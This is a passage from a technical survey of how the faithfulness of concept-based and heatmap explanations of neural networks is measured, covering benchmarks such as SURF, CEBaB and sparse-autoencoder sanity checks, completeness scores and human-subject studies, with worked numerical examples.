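| ConceptSHAP's test, trained to match probabilities | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ConceptSHAP's test, trained to match logits | 0.883 | 0.883 | 0.883 |

ICE's test is a reasonable check of whether the concepts preserve the information the head needs, but it cannot detect wrong importances. An explanation could wrongly assign grass ten times the importance of fur and still get a perfect score.

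In one version of ConceptSHAP's test, the fully random explanation scores far higher than the perfect one. The surrogate, a small network, picked the explained network's top class for 97.6 per cent of images with random concepts, compared with 9.0 per cent with perfect ones. The random explanation did better only on the probabilities and the top class, since its logit error was 168, compared with 1.97 for the perfect explanation. The surrogate has about a million trainable values, so it can apparently learn to recognise the classes from almost any numbers. It could also have reproduced the perfect explanation's logits, so its failure to do so looks like a training problem.

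SURF passes the check, but nearly all of its error appears as soon as the importances are random. Even then, the surrogate picked the right top class for 97.5 per cent of the images. This is probably because SURF is sensitive to the scale of the importances. If one class leads each of the other 100 by 7 logits, its probability is 0.92. Halving every importance keeps the classes in the same order but cuts the lead to 3.5 logits and the probability to 0.25. SURF therefore assigns almost as much error to importances in the wrong units as to meaningless ones.

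### Seven methods on one scale

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven existing methods, with five concepts per class. The last row of the table is the fully random explanation from their earlier check, which had only one concept per class:

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
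| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder puts about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes, and four of the seven methods have a larger logit error than the random explanation.

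That conclusion is too strong for some of the methods. CRAFT's importances are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance and were not designed as weights in a sum. For the dog, the indices of 0.9 and 0.1 would give a logit of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9 instead of 4.0, even though CRAFT had found the right concepts and ranked them correctly. ICE's importances come from TCAV and have a similar problem. For MCD and HU-MCD, however, Kumar and Ahuja calculated the importances from the head's weights, which are in the right units. Part of the gap between these methods and CRAFT may therefore be due to a difference in units. Fitting one scaling factor per method before measuring the error would show how much of the gap this difference explains.

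Even so, a reader cannot calculate the network's output from CRAFT's concepts and their importances. SURF is right to count this as a limitation, but it doesn't mean that CRAFT identified the wrong concepts.

Another difficulty is that SURF tests methods built to explain one class on their accuracy across all 101. Most of the seven methods find the concepts for "dog" using only photographs that the network classified as dogs, but SURF also uses these concepts to calculate the "dog" logit for a photograph of a piano. Kumar and Ahuja themselves name this as a main reason for the large errors. The sparse autoencoder avoids this problem because it uses a single dictionary, with 505 concepts in this test, for every class.

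Whether an explanation should have to account for the logits of other classes depends on the question. To show what counted towards "dog", it needs only the concepts for "dog". But people often ask why the network answered "dog" rather than "wolf", and then the explanation has to get both logits right.

The ranking also changes somewhat with the network and the task. The sparse autoencoder again had the lowest probability error on InceptionV3 (0.226) and VGG11 (0.567), but on VGG11 its surrogate picked the network's top class for only 62 per cent of images, compared with 94 per cent for ICE. In detecting face attributes, MCD's surrogate gave the right yes-or-no answer 97 per cent of the time, the sparse autoencoder's 82 per cent and CRAFT's 20 per cent. CRAFT's result is far below chance, perhaps because Sobol indices have no sign, so its concepts can never count against an attribute.

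Adding concepts did not reliably make the explanations more faithful. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE improved only marginally or got worse on at least one of the two errors. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily until they levelled off, which gives users a sensible point to stop adding concepts. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts, although its developers had claimed a general advantage based on a deletion test.

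SURF's main limit is that it applies only to the final linear layer, the one place where the weights already give an exact explanation. That explanation gets a perfect score, but people learn nothing from it because its only concept for "dog" is whatever the final layer counts as a dog. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF with a test of whether people can understand the concepts. At earlier layers, the rest of the network is not a weighted sum, so a linear surrogate would be wrong even if the concepts were right.

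### Concepts that preserve the prediction

FACE's extra term penalises concepts that change the predicted probabilities, which addresses a failure that a test like ICE's can detect. Bhusal and colleagues took photographs that a ResNet-34 had classified correctly, rebuilt their activations from each method's concepts, and ran the network's head on the rebuilt activations. For the class "train", CRAFT's concepts preserved only 40 per cent of the correct answers. FACE's concepts preserved all of the correct answers in every class tested.

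The size of the improvement depends on the network. On ImageNet with the ResNet-34, the average KL divergence between the original and rebuilt probabilities was 0.359 for ICE, 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.220 for FACE. With a MobileNetV2 the figures were 0.469, 0.400 and 0.221. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, converts these into limits on the probability error:

½ Σ |p_i − p̂_i| ≤ √(KL / 2)

For the ResNet-34, the average error is therefore at most 0.33 with FACE and 0.35 with CRAFT. Both are far below CRAFT's 0.878 in the SURF benchmark. The networks and images differ, and here the network's own head does the final calculation, but the gap is consistent with the suspicion that CRAFT's concepts are better than its SURF score suggests.

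Bhusal and colleagues also scored the methods by deletion and insertion. They set concepts to zero in order of importance, or restored them to a blank representation, and recorded the network's accuracy. Their deletion score is the area *above* the accuracy curve, so higher is better on both measures:

| Method (ResNet-34) | ImageNet: insertion | ImageNet: deletion | CelebA: insertion | CelebA: deletion |
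|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| CRAFT | 0.932 | 0.752 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| FACE | 0.969 | 0.891 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

FACE came first throughout, but putting everything into one concept raises these scores. If a single direction held nearly all the activation for "dog", the prediction would disappear as soon as that direction was removed and return as soon as it was restored. Both scores would be close to perfect, although the explanation would add little to the label "dog". FACE's importances were the most concentrated of the three. It may have found the few concepts that matter or merged several into one, and the scores cannot show which.

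This makes it hard to judge the cases where the methods disagree. For photographs labelled "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was the hair, while FACE's was the face. Bhusal and colleagues take this as evidence that the network relies on facial features, such as signs of age. They may well be right, but recolouring the hair in the photographs and checking whether the label changes would test this directly.

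### From the image to the concept

SURF and FACE test the link between concepts and the output. An explanation can also go wrong earlier, if the concept it reports does not correspond to what is in the image. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tests the link between the image and the concept, using a version of LIME that explains a concept's score instead of the prediction.

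They applied it to photographs of the retina, where the concepts included lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. One set of concepts came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and the other from a model that describes images in words. Neither set was better overall. MedSAM's concepts matched the right locations more closely, and the surrogate explained 85 per cent of the variance in their scores. The other model's concepts scored higher on faithfulness for blood vessels and were more stable when the photographs contained certain artefacts. A single faithfulness score for a concept method can therefore hide large differences between its concepts.

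A high score on this test does not show that a diagnosis depended on the concept, because a model could detect blood vessels perfectly without using them in its decision. The surrogate is also a large collection of decision trees, which may be too complex for anyone to follow. Kumar and Ahuja object that such a surrogate may fit well without making the explanation any clearer.

### Random controls for sparse autoencoders

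Sparse autoencoders came first in the SURF benchmark, but the benchmark did not compare them with an autoencoder whose concepts were partly random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for language models, using that field's standard tests.

The first test used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations well without finding the right concepts.

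In real models nobody knows the right concepts, so Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with one part held at or near its random starting values. They scored these on four tests:

- *Explained variance* measures how well the concepts rebuild the activations.
- *Interpretability* measures whether a language model can predict when a concept will be active from a short description of it.
- *Probing* measures whether a single concept can identify a property such as sentiment.
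- *Editing* replaces the concepts active for one word with those for another. If "Paris" gets the country of "Tokyo", the model should place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

The table gives the results for one design on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
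|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Concept directions kept near their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Concept directions fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Activation patterns fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The fully trained sparse autoencoder scored 0.90 for interpretability, and the one kept near its random start scored 0.88. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that passing the usual tests does not show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful concepts. They call this a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of sparse autoencoders.

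The results justify that warning, but the claim that the random versions "match" the trained ones needs qualifying. The version that comes closest is only partly random, because its directions can move as long as they keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point. That limit still lets each direction reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any direction it needs to represent, whereas unrelated directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681.

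The editing scores also differ more than they appear to. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to move Paris but preserve every other fact. The fully trained version scores 0.22 above that baseline, and the version with fixed random directions only 0.05 above it. On a later layer of the same model, all versions scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could not have shown a difference there. Across all the models and layers, the fully trained version was significantly better in 20 of 30 comparisons on editing and 21 of 30 on probing, though each version had only three training runs.

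Korznikov and colleagues argue that each of an autoencoder's concepts needs to be meaningful by itself, because people label and edit them one at a time. They also addressed the objection that the concepts might be meaningful only as a group, by repeating the probing test with the five best concepts together. The fully trained autoencoders led the best random ones by only 3 to 8 per cent.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found another weakness that good reconstruction hides. They tested whether a concept that is active for a text stays active when the text is paraphrased. In the language model GPT-2, allowing 128 active concepts at a time instead of 32 reduced the reconstruction error, but the chance that a rare concept stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 0.645 to 0.497. Common concepts were much more stable. The autoencoder keeps only the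 highest-scoring concepts, and rare ones often lie so close to the cut-off that a small change in wording pushes them below it. Training the autoencoder to preserve the ranking raised this chance for rare concepts by about 9 percentage points.

Some rare concepts may depend on exact wording, and those should disappear in a paraphrase. For other concepts, an explanation could include the concept for one sentence and omit it for another with the same meaning, even if the language model processed both sentences the same way.

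### Edited reviews

For text, a more direct test is to change the concept in the input and see what the model does. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid people to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews so that only one aspect changed: food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The finished dataset has 15,089 texts, each labelled by five people.

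The true effect of a concept on the model's output f is then a simple subtraction, and an explanation's error is its distance from that effect:

effect = f(edited review) − f(original review)

error = average distance between the effect and the explanation's estimate of it

If the edit lowers the predicted rating by 1.8 stars and an explanation estimates a drop of 1.0, the error is 0.8. In practice f is a list of scores for the five possible ratings, so Abraham and colleagues measured the direction of the change, its size and both together.

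A faithful explanation describes how the model behaves, even when people would judge differently. When the service described in a restaurant review changed from bad to good, people raised their ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but a BERT language model trained on the reviews raised its prediction by 1.42. A faithful explanation has to show that this model gives service too much weight.

Abraham and colleagues tested six concept methods, including TCAV and ConceptSHAP, against a very simple alternative. To estimate how the model's output would change if a review described the food as bad, the alternative finds another real review with bad food and otherwise the same aspects, runs the model on it, and takes the difference between the two outputs. This did best at capturing both the direction and the size of the effects. Only two of the six methods equalled the best result on any measure.

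The comparison was not entirely even, because TCAV and ConceptSHAP, unlike the simple alternative, could not adjust their estimates to the particular change the editor had made. TCAV also measures the effect of a tiny step along a direction, not of rewriting a sentence. Its poor result shows that its scores do not predict the effects of real changes, though many users would expect them to. The edits achieved the intended label 99 per cent of the time, but many changed a large part of the text, so they may not have isolated the intended change perfectly.

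INLP, one of the methods that did well, is a form of concept deletion. It repeatedly trains a classifier to detect a concept in the activations and removes the direction the classifier used, until little is left to detect. It tied for the best result on the direction of the effects, although it was given neither the intended change nor the other aspects. This is some evidence against rejecting deletion altogether, at least when the method keeps searching for other directions that carry the same concept.

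A recent successor, *LIBERTy* (2026), tests explanations of large language models with structural counterfactuals, which are derived from an explicit causal model of how concepts affect one another. This matters when one concept influences another, as when a livelier restaurant is usually noisier. CEBaB's editors had to change the ambiance and leave the noise alone, whereas a structural counterfactual can let the noise rise too and so include the effect that ambiance has on the rating through noise.

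### Comparing concepts with heatmaps

None of these benchmarks scores heatmaps and concept-level explanations on the same scale. Kumar and Ahuja, Bhusal and colleagues, and Abraham and colleagues compare concept methods only with each other or with simple alternatives. Shanklin and colleagues analyze faithfulness measures only for attribution maps and highlighted selections. Fel and colleagues tested both heatmaps and concept-level explanations in their study of wolves and huskies, but they measured how much the explanations helped people rather than how faithful they were.

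The definition of faithfulness in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* requires an explanation to predict the effects of changes that the model's training prepared it for. This definition covers both masks and edits to concepts, as long as the edits keep the activations within the range the model normally produces. But accuracy on masks and accuracy on concept edits would still be separate results.

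Whether concept-level or region-level explanations score as more faithful would probably depend on how the test changes the input. Yeh and colleagues proved that occlusion is optimal when a test hides one region at a time, and a test that edits concepts would similarly favour methods fitted to such edits. A fair comparison needs changes that neither kind of explanation was fitted to, and both kinds must predict the same quantity.

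CEBaB could supply some of these changes. It contains about 5,900 pairs of texts in which one version mentions an aspect and the other leaves it out. If an editor removes the mention of lobster from a review, a concept-level explanation predicts the effect of no longer mentioning the food, and a word-level explanation predicts the sum of the removed words' scores. The experimenter can compare both predictions with the actual change in the rating. This would not work for edits that replace "excellent" with "terrible", because a word's score doesn't measure the effect of the word that replaces it.

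Such a test would also have to limit both explanations to the same length, since a hundred word scores can hold more information than four concept effects. It would also need a random control at each level, because a random heatmap and a random set of concepts may not do equally badly. The fairer comparison is how much each real explanation improves on its own control.

Another approach is to build a network whose correct explanations are known at both levels. *FaCT* (2025) describes an image classifier in which each logit is exactly the sum of its concepts' contributions, and each concept's activation is exactly the sum of the pixels' contributions. Researchers could apply ordinary heatmap and concept methods to this network and compare the results with the built-in contributions. However, the results might not carry over to networks with a standard design, and contributions that add up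 correctly do not always predict the effect of a change, as the Shapley values for the dog photograph showed.

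## What do input-level and concept-level explanations each leave out?

A faithful explanation can still leave out most of what a network does. A heatmap may correctly show that the dog's head mattered in one photograph, but give no information about the next photograph, the score for "wolf" or the activations that led to either score. How much an explanation covers depends on whether we count inputs, outputs or internal activity:

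| What we count | Attribution map | Concept-level explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs it holds for | One | Often a whole class or dataset |
| Outputs it accounts for | One target score | One class, or all classes if they share concepts |
| Internal activity it represents | None | The part of one layer's activations that the concepts can rebuild |

An anchor's coverage, the share of altered inputs that satisfy its rule, belongs in the top row.

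### What a map leaves out

A map scores every part of a photograph but doesn't show which property of those parts the network responded to. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, built a dataset where this matters by pasting pictures of clothes onto ordinary photographs and adding a misleading cue that often matched the label during training. The cue was a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a tint over the whole image. A map can expose the square because the square has its own pixels. But the tint also covers the clothes, so a map that highlights a shirt could look the same whether the network used the shirt's shape or its colour.

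Some of the networks in the study learned to produce maps that agreed with the outline of the clothes, which raised the share of importance inside the outline by up to 14 percentage points on average. Yet when the cue no longer matched the label, average accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the clothes raised it by up to 4.8 points, although this worked less well against the tint. A map that highlights the right object is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the right property of that object.

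A map also describes only one prediction. People can look through many maps for a pattern, which is how the students noticed the snow behind the wolves. Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, object that this invites confirmation bias, and that the patterns people see may not match anything the network uses. Concept methods find patterns computationally instead, but people usually still have to name them.

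### What a set of concepts leaves out

One concept can help explain many predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, found 53 concepts for a network that classifies 50 kinds of animal, many of which applied to several classes. A grass texture, for instance, was important for "squirrel", "rabbit" and "bobcat". But if the network uses something that none of the concepts covers, the explanation omits it, however much it affected the prediction.

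Suppose a network gives "dog" a logit of 8.0, ignoring any constant term. The concepts "fur", "snout" and "ears" contribute 3.6, 2.0 and 0.8. The other 1.6 comes from activations that none of the concepts describes, and is called the *residual*. The concepts then cover

(3.6 + 2.0 + 0.8) / 8.0 = 80 per cent

of the logit. If we drop "ears" to make the explanation shorter, coverage falls to 70 per cent and the residual grows to 2.4.

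Such a percentage is easy to overinterpret. Adding 8.0 to the logit of every class would leave all the probabilities unchanged but reduce the three concepts' coverage of the "dog" logit to 40 per cent. Coverage can also exceed 100 per cent. If the concepts contributed 10.0 and the residual −2.0, the concepts would cover 125 per cent of the same 8.0 logit.

High coverage of each class can even go with low coverage of the difference between them. Suppose the runner-up is "wolf", with a logit of 7.0:

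| Source | "Dog" | "Wolf" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 3.6 | 3.4 | 0.2 |
| Snout | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Ears | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Residual | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Logit | 8.0 | 7.0 | 1.0 |

The concepts account for 80 per cent of the "dog" logit and 90 per cent of the "wolf" logit, but only 10 per cent of the difference between the two. They therefore explain very little about why the network chose "dog" over "wolf".

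### Completeness and the decoder

ConceptSHAP's completeness score measures how well the concepts account for the network's outputs over a whole dataset. It is the share of the network's above-chance accuracy that remains when a trained decoder rebuilds the activations from the concepts.

On film reviews labelled positive or negative, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a network with 90 per cent accuracy. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent, so the concepts preserved an accuracy of 50 + 0.97 × 40 = 88.8 per cent. Completeness is based on how often predictions match the correct labels, not the network's own output, so a score of 0.97 does not mean that the concepts reproduced 97 per cent of the network's answers. If the original network and the version rebuilt from concepts never made the same mistake, they would disagree on 10 + 11.2 = 21.2 per cent of the reviews.

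Completeness also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of concepts. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that answers "yes" when an odd number of concepts are present, where each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows whether each concept is present can predict the answer perfectly, but if they are missing this information for even one concept, they can only guess, so completeness falls from 1 to 0.

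A concept's importance, meaning its share of the completeness, also doesn't measure how much the concept changes predictions. In the film reviews, a concept that matched blunt condemnation ("worst", "awful") had an importance of 0.280, and one that matched milder negative wording ("not", "doesn't") had 0.306. Yeh and colleagues added typical phrases for each concept to the end of the test reviews. The blunt phrases lowered the average prediction from 0.516 to 0.103, while the milder ones lowered it only to 0.364. The milder concept probably has the higher importance because, as they suggest, it identifies weakly negative reviews that the blunt one misses.

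The definition of completeness assumes the best possible decoder, but researchers have to train one. Yeh and colleagues used a small network with 500 hidden units. If the training goes badly, the score understates what the concepts contain. If the decoder is very flexible, it can extract information that no reader could. This is how random concepts scored higher than perfect ones in Kumar and Ahuja's version of the test.

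Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define separate errors for the information that the concepts lose, whatever the decoder, and for the output that a particular decoder produces. In tests on a ResNet-50, they rebuilt the activations with each method's own decoder and ran the network's head on them. Training new heads directly on the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9 per cent, so the decoder made little difference for these methods. Decoding is harder in ConceptSHAP, because the method first sets weak concept scores to zero and rescales the rest.

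### The residual in MCD

MCD avoids a trained decoder by including the residual in the explanation. It groups similar activations and represents each group by several directions, which together form one concept. The residual is one further component, made up of everything perpendicular to all the concepts. The concepts and the residual add up exactly to the original activations, so at the final layer their contributions add up to the class logit, apart from the constant term.

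Kůr and colleagues show that, at the final layer, any method has this property if its components add up exactly to the activations. An exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts are good. Randomly chosen directions plus a residual would also give an exact sum, but the residual might contain nearly everything of interest.

To measure how much the concepts themselves cover, MCD compares the residual with the weights w that the final layer uses for the class:

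completeness = 1 − |w_residual|² / |w|²

Here w_residual is the part of the weights that lies outside the concepts. Suppose a layer has two activations with weights of 3 and 4, and the only concept covers the first. The completeness is 1 − 16/25 = 0.36. An image with activations (2, 0.5) has a logit of 6 + 2 = 8, and the concept accounts for 75 per cent of it. An image with activations (0, 2) also has a logit of 8, but the concept accounts for none of it. Completeness describes the class weights, so the share of a single prediction that the concepts account for can be far higher or lower.

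The same gap appears in a real example, a photograph of a police van that Vielhaben and colleagues explained with just enough concepts to reach a completeness of 0.5. The five concepts seemed to correspond to windows and livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres, while the residual covered mainly the background. Only the residual lowered the "police van" logit, so the concepts together contributed more than 100 per cent of it, although they covered only half of the class weights as measured by completeness.

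MCD also makes two heatmaps for each concept, one showing where it appears and one showing where it affects the class score. Over the test images, the first map and the positive part of the second had an average correlation of only 0.45, so a map of where the network found "livery" is a poor guide to where livery raised the class score.

### What sparse autoencoders fail to rebuild

A sparse autoencoder also leaves a residual, the difference between the original activations and its reconstruction of them. In Korznikov and colleagues' test on Gemma-2-2B, the fully trained autoencoder explained 85 per cent of the variance in one layer's activations, so its concepts left out the other 15 per cent.

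This does not mean that 15 per cent of the output is missing. The later part of the network may respond strongly to the lost activity or hardly at all. Kůr and colleagues prove a limit:

error in the output ≤ L × error in the activations

L is the most that the output of the rest of the network can change per unit change in the activations. For one logit at the final layer, L is the length of the logit's weight vector. If that length is 4 and the typical reconstruction error is 0.5, the typical error in the logit is at most 2.0.

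They compared this limit with the actual errors of a sparse autoencoder and four other concept-finding methods. Just before the ResNet-50's final layer, the actual error was about a quarter of the limit, or 0.5 in the example. Slightly earlier, before the network averages over positions in the image, it was about a tenth of the limit. Most of the lost activity was in directions that had little effect on the head's output, and errors at different positions partly cancelled out.

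That is reassuring about average predictions in this network, but the tests used only 5 to 50 concepts and measured outputs close to the layer being explained. They provide little evidence about autoencoders with thousands of concepts in the middle of a language model, where many later layers process a reconstruction that lacks whatever the autoencoder lost.

### Which kind helps people more?

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether heatmaps teach people to predict a network's answers. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of 723 who passed their checks. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without any explanation. Some participants saw heatmaps while learning, and others saw only the images and answers. A control group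 saw maps of visually striking areas, which did not depend on the network.

Each of the three tasks used a different network. The first distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, the second distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, and the third distinguished kit foxes from red foxes. The third network had misclassified half of the images used in its task. The table gives each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no maps. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

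| Map | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Maps clearly helped participants when the network relied on the background, helped a little with leaves, and did not help with foxes. The test was demanding for maps because each one explains a single prediction, and participants had to generalise to new images. Generalising from a few maps is easier when one simple rule, such as "snow means wolf", accounts for most of the answers.

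The study was also too small to detect slight benefits. With about 30 people per group answering 21 questions each, a difference of around five percentage points could be due to chance.

Colin and colleagues checked whether deletion scores predicted which maps would help people. The relationship was weak and possibly negative, and some of the least helpful methods had among the best scores. A deletion score alone is therefore not enough reason to choose a map for human readers. The result leaves open whether faithfulness is useful to people, because deletion is a doubtful measure of it. Colin and colleagues also cite earlier work that found no link between how closely maps match human annotations and how much they help people make decisions.

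Their preferred explanation for the failure on foxes is that maps show *where* to look but not *what* to look for. Knowing that the ears matter is little help if both species' ears look much alike. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions looked more similar across the two classes. However, the wolf and fox tasks also differed in other ways, such as the design of the network that classified the images.

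Supplying the missing "what" through concepts does not always solve the problem. Fel and colleagues' experiments with CRAFT used the same pair of foxes, and the concepts didn't help there either. Perhaps the concepts did not capture the relevant difference, non-experts could not recognise it, or no simple rule describes the network's mistakes.

For wolves and huskies, CRAFT's combination of concepts and heatmaps clearly beat Grad-CAM, but the concepts alone barely did. The figures for Grad-CAM, occlusion and no explanation match the averages from Colin and colleagues' study, so the experiment apparently compared new participants with the earlier groups. This is weaker evidence than a comparison that assigned people to all the conditions at random, but the combination's 12-point lead is large.

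Two further studies tested whether people can understand the concepts themselves. Yeh and colleagues used artificial images in which only five of 15 shapes affected the labels. Participants looked at examples of each concept and named the shape that the examples shared. They identified all five relevant shapes when the concepts were chosen for completeness, and an average of three when the concepts came from ACE. Only eight people tested each method, but the task had a known correct answer, which is rare in this field.

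In the 2025 study for *FaCT*, 38 volunteers rated how interpretable concepts were from 1 to 5, and they rated the network's learned concepts much higher than its individual channels. Adding a heatmap of each concept raised the ratings of early-layer concepts by about 0.5 on average. But the detailed comparison covers concepts that averaged 2.5 or less without heatmaps, and concepts selected for low ratings would tend to score higher when rated again anyway. High ratings also don't show that people could use the concepts to predict what the network will do.

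### A network built to be explained

FaCT connects the two kinds of explanation by changing the network, so that logits split exactly into concepts and concepts into pixels. There are two parts to the design:

1. The layers are *B-cos* layers, which have no constant terms and respond most strongly when the input points in the same direction as the weights. For any given input, a stack of such layers is equivalent to a single table of weights, so the output splits exactly into one contribution per input value.
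2. A sparse autoencoder sits between two of the layers. The later layers receive only the activations that it has rebuilt from its concepts, so its residual cannot affect the output.

FaCT discards the autoencoder's residual, so its explanations don't need to account for it. This lowered accuracy on ImageNet by less than 3 per cent compared with the same B-cos networks without an autoencoder. The larger drawback is that the explanation is exact only for this specially built network. A hospital that wants to understand the standard classifier it already uses would have to replace it with a FaCT network, and the explanation would then describe the new network rather than the original classifier.

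When one network labelled a basketball photograph "volleyball", heatmaps for the two classes did not make clear why. The design's concepts showed that a ball, jerseys and bare limbs had counted towards both classes, while other concepts had counted towards only one. Because all the classes share one set of concepts, a reader can compare the two logits concept by concept, as in the table for "dog" and "wolf".

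An exact sum still does not predict what happens when a concept disappears, because the weights depend on the input. Take a single B-cos unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and this formula:

output = (weights · input) × |cosine of the angle between them|

For two concepts with strengths of 3 and 4, the cosine is 1 and the output is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.0, of which the second concept contributes 3.2. Removing that concept lowers the cosine to 0.6 and the output to 1.8 × 0.6 = 1.08, a fall of 3.92. The contribution correctly gives the concept's share of the output, but it underestimates the effect of removing the concept.

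In practice, the contributions were still a good guide to which concepts to remove. Deleting concepts in order of their contributions lowered the logits and the overall accuracy faster than deleting them in order of their gradients or CRAFT's Sobol indices. In an early layer, removing only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts contributed to every decision, so the network depends heavily on them, but they do little to explain why one image got a different label from another.

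### Detail, brevity and fidelity

Colin and colleagues point out that a list of all a network's parameters would be a completely faithful explanation that nobody could understand. Every usable explanation has to leave something out, and in the dog example we can calculate how much:

| Concepts shown | Share of the logit covered | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 45% | 4.4 |
| Fur, snout | 70% | 2.4 |
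| Fur, snout, ears | 80% | 1.6 |

Real explanations can be much longer. One version of FaCT allows 16 active concepts at each of 49 positions, so up to 784 could contribute to a single prediction, though far fewer account for most of the positive contribution. Kumar and Ahuja found that adding concepts did not reliably make existing methods more faithful.

Counting concepts can also make an explanation seem simpler than it is. MCD needs fewer concepts than other methods to reach the same completeness, because each of its concepts can span several directions. But such a concept may combine several properties, which the reader then has to identify. At the extreme, one concept covers the whole object. Vielhaben and colleagues found that two variants that forced concepts to be perpendicular consistently produced only one relevant concept per image. They note that a concept that highlights the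 entire object provides no more insight than an ordinary heatmap.

Showing the residual alongside the concepts tells readers how much a short explanation leaves out. For example, "fur 3.6, snout 2.0, everything else 2.4" is hardly longer than a list of two concepts, and it still adds up to 8.0.
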